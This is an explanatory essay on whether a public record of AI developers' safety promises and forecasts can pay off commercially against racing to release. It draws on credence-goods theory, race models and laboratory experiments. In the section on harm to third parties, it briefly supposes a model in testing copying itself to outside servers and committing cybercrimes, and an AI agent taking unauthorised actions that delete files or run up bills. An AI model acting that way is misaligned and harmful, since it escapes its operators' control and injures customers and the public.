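# Whether a verifiable safety record can compete with speed in the market for frontier AI

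## What a safety track record is and when customers would pay for it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to individuals, governments and other businesses, many of which build the models into their own products. Several of these developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Many of the commitments in these policies are voluntary, so a developer that breaks them may face no penalty from a court or regulator. Customers could penalize it instead by switching to another developer, and could reward developers that keep their commitments by paying them more.

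A developer that tests a model for longer releases it later, and a rival may sign up the customers in the meantime. To justify the delay, a good safety record has to bring in more money than releasing first would. Decades before modern AI, economists developed a fairly simple theory of when a good reputation is worth that much to a seller.

### Promises and forecasts

A safety track record is a dated, public list of a developer's safety promises and forecasts, with the outcome of each. Suppose a developer promises on 3 March to give an outside laboratory four weeks to test whether its next model can help people make biological weapons, before the model goes on sale. If the model goes on sale on 20 June and the laboratory confirms that it had access for only nine days, the promise is recorded as broken.

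In a hypothetical forecast about the same model, the developer predicts on 10 January that it will release the model between 1 April and 31 May. It releases the model on 20 June, so the forecast is wrong by twenty days.

Forecasts of release dates belong on the list because they come due often and anyone can check them. They give customers early evidence of whether to believe what a company says about its own models. This evidence is indirect, since a company can release on time and still be careless. A late release is not misconduct, and extra testing may even have caused it.

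The list is only useful if the developer makes its commitments before the outcome is known, keeps its failures public and lets outsiders check the entries. Even then it only records conduct, so a developer can keep its promise of four weeks' testing and still miss a dangerous capability. And a complete, accurate list will have no effect on sales if no customer consults it before signing a contract.

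### What a customer can see

The value of such a list to customers depends on what they can find out without it. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can inspect the quality of a search good, such as clothes, before paying, but they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Phillip Nelson set out this classification in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using them, the usual example being car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a needlessly large one.

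*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two meanings of the term. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell afterwards whether they are better off, as with the car. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't see whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. Safety testing of AI models looks closer to the second. A customer may want a carefully tested model, but a hastily tested one can draft the same contract equally well. The first meaning also partly applies, because few customers could say how much testing is enough.

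Customers can check some qualities of an AI model more easily than others. Before signing a contract, a customer can compare prices and try the model on sample tasks. It will notice an outage within minutes. It may learn of a data leak if the stolen records surface or the developer admits it. It cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested the model for catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

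Customers can't reliably tell which developer is safer by waiting for accidents. Suppose one developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a rival's has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first would still go five years without a catastrophe about 95% of the time, against 99.5% for the second, so customers would barely notice a tenfold difference in risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, adds that a "wait and see" approach exposes customers and the public to the failures it relies on for information, some of which could be irreversible. The paper compares AI models with aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate either. Developers' own knowledge is also limited, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input.

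Safety cases could narrow the gap. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers who build on a frontier model would benefit from having a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently make them available. A track record is a cruder substitute. It shows customers whether the developer did the testing it promised, but not how good that testing was.

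Sellers in other markets do exploit this kind of ignorance. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a survey of the research, describes a Swiss study in which a patient with healthy teeth visited 180 dentists and 50 recommended treatment. In another study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour. These sellers made money by doing too much, whereas a developer in a hurry gains by doing too little, so the figures don't show how often AI developers skimp. But they are a reason not to assume that professional pride will prevent the problem.

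### The reputation condition

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the basic argument for relying on reputation. It assumes a market in which no court enforces promises about quality, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers cannot tell good quality from poor before they pay. A seller can then profit once by selling poor goods at the price of good ones. The only deterrent is losing the profit it would have made from those customers later.

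In a simplified form, a developer keeps a promise when

g ≤ p × m × δ/(1 − δ)

Here g is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, p is the chance that customers notice, and m is the profit the developer loses in every later period if they do. δ (delta) is how much a dollar of profit next period is worth to the developer today, as a fraction of a dollar. Next period's loss is therefore worth δm today, the one after that δ²m, and so on forever. These losses add up to m × δ/(1 − δ), and multiplying by p gives the expected loss.

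If interest is the only reason to discount the future, at a rate r per period, then δ = 1/(1 + r) and the fraction reduces to 1/r. At 5% interest, a seller caught cheating loses the equivalent of twenty periods' profit, which would deter most people. Klein and Leffler set p = 1 by assuming that if a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never forget.

Klein and Leffler find that reputation fails if prices are too low, even when customers are this well informed. When competition pushes the price down to the cost of making good products, honest sellers earn no extra profit, so m is zero and cheating is always more profitable. Buyers who want quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler describe the extra as "protection money". It gives the seller a reputation premium, which is the extra profit it earns over time because buyers trust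 it and loses if they catch it breaking a promise.

A guarantee of quality isn't worth much to a buyer who can make do with more of a cheaper, worse product. Klein and Leffler give medicines as a case where such a guarantee is worth a good deal. By the same logic, a hospital has more reason than an advertising agency to pay for assurance about an AI model.

Suppose a developer has promised three months of safety testing before its next release. Skipping the tests would let it launch ahead of a rival and gain $2 billion. If customers found out, it would lose $200 million of profit in every later quarter.

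| Weight on next quarter (δ) | Chance that customers notice (p) | Expected loss | Gain from breaking the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | $0.95 billion | $2 billion | Broken |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | $2.85 billion | $2 billion | Kept |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | $0.60 billion | $2 billion | Broken |

When δ is 0.95, the break-even point is about a 53% chance, p, that customers notice. A public track record could plausibly raise p from below that figure to above it, which is the main commercial case for keeping such records.

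With δ at 0.8, the record is no longer enough. Even certain detection would cost the developer only $0.8 billion, so it breaks the promise however well informed its customers are. At a 75% chance of detection, customers would have to take away about $670 million a quarter to make the developer keep its promise, more than three times as much as before. A weight of 0.8 a quarter is severe, since it makes a dollar of profit a year away worth 41 cents today, compared with 81 cents at 0.95. Interest rates alone would never produce it, but δ also covers the chance that the market will still look much the same next quarter, which is uncertain in AI.

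The condition's simplifications tend to overstate how well reputation deters cheating. It assumes that customers who leave never return. In practice, some will forgive the company, and others will find it too expensive to move their software to another supplier. Klein and Leffler note that cheating also becomes more profitable when new customers haven't heard of the breach or old ones forget it. But the condition also assumes that the company cares only about profit, which is something of a worst case. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis but don't find it plausible, because the people who run and staff these companies care what their products do.

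### What a race does to the terms

Race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may reach the market first, raises g directly. According to Askell and colleagues, the first company to market can gain customers who then find it hard to switch, as well as early access to scarce hardware, data and research talent. The longer a promised test takes, the more of these advantages a developer risks losing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise warns that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

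The effect on δ is less obvious. Reputation works because the seller expects to sell to the same customers again under similar conditions. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with little future to protect. A company that believes the next release could give it a lasting lead, or fears that coming third would put it out of business, will care less about what customers think of it in two years.

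Klein and Leffler consider the extreme case in which everyone knows which period will be the seller's last. The seller will cheat in that period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay extra, so the seller has no future premium to protect in the period before and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so buyers never trust the seller at all. Reputation can survive if the end date is uncertain. No AI company has a known final period, but a widespread belief that the contest will soon be over would also weaken the incentive to protect a reputation.

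Competition can also shrink m. Trout's review of research on accidents and market structure in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that reputation loses force as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike, which fits Klein and Leffler's point about thin profit margins. But the same research also finds that when products are close substitutes, firms sometimes compete for customers by being safer, and can even spend more on safety than is efficient. This requires customers to see the difference in safety, so it seems more likely with outages than with biological weapons testing.

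There are other reasons to doubt that the pressure to race always outweighs the value of a reputation. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so being first is not always an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases. Growing demand also gives a seller more reason to protect its reputation, because it has more future profit to lose. If the lost profit in the example started at $200 million and grew by 10% a quarter, the expected loss in the last row of the table would rise from $0.6 billion to $1 billion. The developer would still profit from breaking its promise, but by less. Estimating how large these effects are for actual developers requires the formal models of racing and evidence.

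### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

So far the argument has taken for granted that customers who notice a broken safety promise will mind. For many promises this is doubtful. Trout separates accidents whose victims are the product's customers from accidents whose victims are third parties. A company whose AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down its own platform is a customer who has suffered harm. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits a series of cybercrimes, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Third-party harm of this kind gives buyers much less reason to punish the seller, and Trout concludes that markets discipline it less well. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and argues that insurers could help fill the gap.)

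Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost the world $100 billion, and that one firm's decision to buy from the more careful developer lowers the chance of it by one in a million. The decision is worth $100,000 to the world. If the firm would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage, its share of that benefit is $10. If the careful developer charges $20,000 more, the firm has no commercial reason to pay, even though the world as a whole would gain if it did. Greenhouse gas emissions pose the same problem. A government that expected to bear half the damage would have reason to pay the extra $20,000, but few customers are governments.

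In the reputation condition, the problem is m. Customers may know that the developer skipped its weapons tests, so that p is close to 1, and still keep buying. A better track record cannot help with that. Lawsuits cannot be relied on to make up the difference in the worst cases either, because a catastrophe may cost more than the developer could pay with all its assets.

Goodwill makes customers only somewhat more willing to pay for a supplier's safety record. Even a customer who wants to reduce the risk to the world has no particular reason to do so through its choice of supplier. If a developer publishes its safety research, rivals can use it, and their customers benefit without paying for it.

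Harm to customers and harm to the public often have the same causes. An AI agent that takes unauthorised actions could endanger the public, and it could also run up a customer's bills or delete their files. Security that keeps thieves from stealing a model may also protect customers' data. Customers may also treat a developer's public promises as evidence of its general habits, reasoning that a company that cuts corners when testing its models for weapons risks will cut them elsewhere. If so, a developer could earn a reputation premium from practices that mostly protect people other than its customers.

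Some theory supports a limited version of this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model in their customer service chatbots. Only the agencies pay when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and it can negotiate a higher fee. But it may invest too little, because the fee gives it only part of the improvement's value. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, where it is least certain that customers' interests overlap with the public's.

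The overlap probably varies a lot from one practice to another. Testing whether an AI agent takes unauthorised actions helps both a bank and the public, but testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons does very little for the bank, unless it treats the tests as a sign of something else it cares about. Only customers' purchases can show whether they see the tests that way and move their business accordingly.

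## How racing changes safety choices: models and an experiment

The reputation condition assumes that the gain from breaking a promise is a fixed sum of money. In a race, that gain depends on how fast the other developers move, and they face the same problem when choosing their speed. Economists have studied such races, mostly for patents, since at least the 1970s, and several have recently applied the theory to AI.

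### More competitors, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

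They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A simple contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed helps to show why. If two firms are level and one becomes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With ten level firms, the same change raises a firm's chance from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. Extra speed brings a larger relative gain in a crowded race because almost all of the prize would otherwise go to rivals.

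When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every firm $60 billion. With two firms and a 10% risk of catastrophe, each firm has an even chance of winning and expects to gain $39 billion. With five firms and a 30% risk, each expects to lose $4 billion (a fifth of 70% of $100 billion, less 30% of $60 billion).

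A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe. If its departure cuts the risk only from 30% to 28%, the firm can expect to lose $16.8 billion and has no chance of winning the prize. So it stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when firms choose to invest.

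These results depend on a very large prize for coming first. Coming first seems to matter less in today's AI market, where several developers sell similar systems. But the prize in these theoretical models is AGI, and a developer could accept being second in sales this year while still fearing being second to reach AGI. Nobody has measured the risk or the prize well enough to say whether the industry is above the critical number.

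The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward. Below the critical number, they also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms put some of them into safety, but above it they increase the risk. For this reason, the three economists don't think restricting access to chips always helps.

### Promises that slow rivals down

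Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach. If rivals believe the commitment, they have less to fear from the firm and can move some resources from speed to safety. The firm gives up some of its chance of winning but faces less risk from its rivals' AGI.

Rivals have reason to doubt a firm's promise to slow down. Once they have slowed down too, the firm could win more easily by breaking its promise and speeding up again. Rivals can foresee this, so an announcement alone shouldn't change their behavior. Before they choose their own speed, they need to know that the firm would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, and they need some way to check that the firm is keeping it. A contract with a large penalty or an outside auditor with the power to delay a release might be enough. An exception for what competitors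 do, like the one Anthropic has included in its safety framework, makes a promise easier to keep but leaves rivals less certain how fast the company will go.

Visibility also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. When neither firm is ahead, they can both pause as long as their AI isn't too far ahead of progress in safety. This joint pause is harder to sustain if each firm can hide how capable its AI is.

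It is less certain that rivals will slow down even when they do believe the promise. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they may speed up instead. In this model each lab has a base value B, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and competes for an additional prize Π (pi). When N level labs are racing and one slows slightly, the others slow down only if

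Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than three times the base value, and with five, more than fifteen times. When one lab holds back, its rivals are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But each further month of lead then also adds more to their chance of winning. This second effect is stronger when the prize is small or there are many labs. In Gan's main example, which has three labs, a large slowdown by one makes the others slow down, but only partly. A rule that binds all three reduces the risk much more.

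This makes it less plausible that one careful developer could slow the whole industry by setting an example. With four or five serious competitors, its restraint could even make the others go faster.

### An experiment with two players

The models assume that firms work out their own interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished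 level split the points.

Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two players who both chose Safe got one point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got two. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. But at the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of ending with nothing.

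These rules imply the following average earnings for each player, in points, when both stick to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, players do far better if both are careful. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who made one Unsafe move against such a rival would earn about 99 points on average instead of 59. A developer faces the same temptation when it could skip one test and launch first.

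After the first round, participants chose Unsafe in 64% of moves in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting it. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

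The 10% group took significantly more risks in a direct comparison. However, the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in risk-taking is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

In an exploratory analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how a rival's last move was related to a player's next one. They looked at players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. In one of the two most detailed regressions, these players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (the coefficient is 0.64, and e^0.64 ≈ 1.9). A player who chose Unsafe half the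 time after a rival's Safe move would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

A simpler regression gives odds 2.4 times as high. But the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives odds 1.3 times as high, and that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

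The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In one regression, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out players' first moves. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when they were ahead.

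Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and do not show that one move caused the next. The game also has only two players, who risk only their own money, and no customers who could reward the more careful one. Both players could see every move the other made, which is far more than any developer discloses. Rivals would also read a public safety record. If developers react as these players seem to have done, evidence that a competitor is cutting corners could encourage them to do the same, and evidence of care could help keep them careful.

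### When business customers pay for accidents

Tsoy's supply-chain model does include customers, the travel agencies that bear the cost of their chatbots' mistakes. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can then add their own safety training before competing for travelers.

The order matters because the developer has already spent the money when the negotiations begin. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $6 million and saves each of ten agencies $1 million. The eleven companies together would be $4 million better off with the training. But if each agency negotiates to keep half of its savings, the developer collects only $5 million in higher fees. It would lose $1 million on the training, so it skips it.

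Tsoy finds that in such cases the agencies would be willing as a group to pay the developer more, but when each negotiates separately, none has a reason to pay for an improvement that also helps its competitors. The developer does invest more as the number of agencies grows, because the same training lets it charge each of them a higher fee. It also invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed.

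Here, competing agencies generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from the others. In the race for AGI, by contrast, caution makes a firm more likely to lose.

This is encouraging for the kinds of safety that protect the customer, but it is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes. Tsoy's main model also has only one developer. If there were several, an agency could threaten to take its business elsewhere, which might force developers to be safer but would also give each of them a reason to launch early.

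### Why companies do not simply agree to slow down

If every developer would prefer a slower race, a rule that applies to all of them would let them be more careful without falling behind. UChicago Harris reports that this is how Bueno de Mesquita explains why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions. A voluntary agreement is less stable because, in Gan's model, any lab that had agreed to the slow common pace would gain by speeding up again.

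An agreement between competitors may also be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

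According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They complain that the companies replaced "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

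Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and, in the essay, asked the US government to help with such discussions, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that none of the four companies immediately responded to a request for comment, and that President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling, so the claim that a few public statements amount to an agreement remains untested.

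On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan notes that it contains no penalties and does not address the companies' pace of AI development, the focus of Amodei's proposal.

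The lawsuit makes reputation more important as an alternative to agreements between developers. A developer can publish its own promises and keep them without an agreement with anyone, and even these plaintiffs accept that it may slow down alone. But the plaintiffs are paying customers who sued because they expect to lose something if progress slows. Four people can't speak for more than a billion users, but their complaint shows that customers may also want speed.

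### What a reputation reward would have to change

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a reputation premium could make a developer's promise to stay slow credible. A developer that would lose enough sales by speeding up would have a reason to keep its promise even after its rivals slowed. The premium would have to be large compared with the value of winning the race, and rivals would need to see that the developer could lose it by speeding up. Simply paying careful developers more might backfire, because above the critical number of firms, richer firms make a catastrophe more likely. A premium with no lasting obligation could therefore end up funding faster development.

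Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how much customers could reduce the advantage of a head start. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab has its base value and a chance of winning the prize, and that chance depends partly on how early the lab arrives. With the main settings, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Customers could weaken this advantage by waiting for a developer with a better safety record, or by switching to it later.

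| Three labs | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with timing half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the model's racing figures, 18 months and 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set how decisive timing is so that the labs would race at that speed. The table therefore isn't a forecast, but it suggests that customers could make a large difference without removing the advantage of being first.

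Gan's equations also imply that if all three labs were following the slow common rule, a lab that sped up enough to arrive a month earlier would raise its expected value by about 2.7%, even after counting its share of the added risk. To keep the lab slow, customers would have to offer a reward that offsets this gain. For a developer worth $500 billion, that would be about $13 billion for each month of delay.

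A record of safety spending alone would do less. Gan considers a requirement that every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, five times the usual amount. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond by racing harder and putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. To slow the labs down, the record would also have to cover when they release models and how long they test them.

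In the experiment's terms, customers could either punish reckless winners or reward careful players. Punishment would resemble a higher risk of a setback, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how people played. The experiment had no reward for a clean record. In the nine-round example with a 90% maximum risk, that reward would have to be worth about 40 points to remove the temptation to make one Unsafe move against a careful rival. That is a lot compared with the prize of 100, and the careful player would need to receive it even after losing the race.

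The customers in Tsoy's model already want to pay for safety, and they know how much safety training the developer has done before they negotiate. Real customers mostly don't know this, so a track record could supply some of the information that customers have in the model. It would not change how the two sides split the benefit or stop agencies from relying on others to pay. Larger fees for developers with good records would help with ordinary accidents, but agencies would first need a reason to care about the part of the record that covers catastrophes that mainly hurt other people.

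## An experiment on goods whose quality buyers cannot check

A seller whose customers can't check its work can profit by doing less than they need. Economists have set up small laboratory markets to see how often sellers do this and what stops them. In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues published the first large experiment of this kind, which had 936 undergraduate participants and compared reputation with three other possible remedies.

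### One round of the game

The students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers, and kept the same roles for 16 rounds. In each round, each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, but didn't know which. A low-quality treatment fixed only a minor problem and cost the seller 2 points. A high-quality treatment fixed either kind and cost 6. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it worked and nothing if it failed. Four points were worth €1, and participants earned about €14 on average.

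The seller first posted a price for each treatment. The buyer saw the prices and decided whether to trade. If the buyer stayed out, each received 1.6 points. If they traded, the seller learned whether the problem was minor or major, provided one of the treatments and charged one of the two prices. In the basic version, the seller did not have to provide the right treatment or charge the matching price.

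When buyers could not choose between sellers, the most common prices were 6 for the low-quality treatment and 8 for the high-quality one. At those prices, honest and dishonest sellers would produce these results.

| Buyer's problem | What the seller does | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Provides high quality, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Provides low quality, charges 8 (undertreatment) | −8 | 6 |
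| Minor | Provides low quality, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Provides low quality, charges 8 (overcharging) | 2 | 6 |
| Minor | Provides high quality, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |

Undertreatment, which means doing too little to fix the problem, does the most damage. The seller gains 4 points compared with honesty, but the buyer loses 10. Overtreatment means doing more than the problem requires, which wastes the extra 4 points that the better treatment costs. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller did, which only moves 2 points from the buyer to the seller.

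A buyer who ends the round with −8 points knows that the seller cheated, but one who ends with 2 points can't tell whether the seller fixed a major problem honestly, overcharged for a minor one, or overtreated it.

### What theory predicts

Dulleck and colleagues switched four features on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market.

- Liability: the seller had to provide a treatment that fixed the problem.
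- Verifiability: the seller had to charge the price of the treatment provided. The buyer could then see which treatment it was, though not whether a major problem had made it necessary.
- Reputation: each seller kept the same identification number, so buyers could look back at how that seller had treated them. They could not see how the seller had treated anyone else.
- Competition: buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one. Without competition, the computer paired each buyer with a random seller.

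If everyone is rational and cares only about their own earnings, the basic market should collapse. Once a buyer has agreed to trade, the seller earns most by providing the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to the buyer on average. Prices are whole numbers and the buyer can get 1.6 points by staying out, so the buyer will pay at most 3. But at that price the seller earns only 1 point and would do better to stay out.

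Liability should solve the problem. The seller has to fix major problems, and has no reason to overtreat minor ones because it can provide the cheap treatment and still charge the higher price. Buyers expect to pay that price every time, and accept it if it is no more than 8.

In theory, verifiability works just as well, but only if the gap between the seller's prices equals the gap between its costs. A seller that posts prices of 6 and 10, for example, earns 4 points on either treatment and gains nothing by providing the wrong one. Buyers can work this out from the prices, so they should be willing to trade.

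In theory, reputation alone should change nothing. Everyone knew that the 16th round was the last, so trust should unravel backwards from the end, as in Klein and Leffler's example. Competition should lower prices and revive trade, because a seller with several customers can accept 1 point from each. Without liability or verifiability, however, those customers would still always get the cheap treatment. Reputation could help only when buyers could both recognise sellers and choose between them, since they could then reward an honest seller by coming back.

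### What happened

The table gives results for ten of the 16 versions. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a major problem who traded and got the cheap treatment. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved, compared with everyone staying out.

| Features switched on | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Efficiency | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
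| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 7.1 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 6.4 |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% | 7.8 |
| Liability, verifiability | 82% | Impossible | 81% | 7.5 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% | 7.1 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% | 5.4 |
| Competition, reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% | 5.8 |
| Verifiability, reputation | 60% | 38% | 30% | 6.6 |
| Verifiability, competition, reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% | 5.6 |
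| Liability, competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% | 5.4 |

Liability raised efficiency from 18% to 84%. The software prevented undertreatment under liability, so the other effects are more informative. Buyers traded far more often, and the remaining forms of cheating did little damage. Sellers overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, but the gap between the two prices was usually small. Buyers paid somewhat more for the protection.

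Contrary to the prediction, verifiability had no significant effect on trade or efficiency. Sellers rarely chose prices that would have made them trustworthy. About 95% of the posted price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable, and about 4% made both treatments equally profitable.

Sellers sometimes chose the wrong treatment even when both treatments were equally profitable. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points either way, while a buyer with a minor problem gets 6 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. Sellers at these prices overtreated 38% of such buyers. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers and could equalize earnings by overtreating, at no cost to themselves.

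The basic market did not collapse, partly because some sellers were honest without any rule requiring it. About 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But buyers earned only 1 point a round on average, compared with the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out. Across the two versions without liability, reputation or competition, buyers traded again 57% of the time after a treatment that worked, but only 32% after one that failed.

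Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and brought in more buyers. It did not significantly change undertreatment, and it raised efficiency significantly only when buyers could also see which treatment they had received. With both liability and competition, buyers did very well, but sellers earned only about 1.2 points a round and would have been better off staying out of the market. AI developers could face a similar result if they had to meet a high testing standard while competing mainly on price.

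### Why knowing the seller helped so little

Reputation alone increased trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Efficiency rose from 18% to 27%, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count as an improvement in their review, though the rise was not statistically significant. Sellers gained from the extra trade, while buyers earned slightly less (0.75 points instead of 1, also not significant). Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise sellers may have made buyers too trusting.

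The reputation condition's p (the chance that customers notice) and m (the profit the seller then loses) were both small in this experiment. A seller who always provided the cheap treatment would still satisfy every buyer with a minor problem, so a single trade had only an even chance of exposing the seller. Each buyer met a given seller about four times in 16 rounds, and often didn't trade. When a buyer did catch a seller, the other three buyers never heard about it. The buyer couldn't switch to a better seller, only refuse to trade the next time the computer paired them. In related experiments where buyers always detected poor quality, reputation had a much larger effect.

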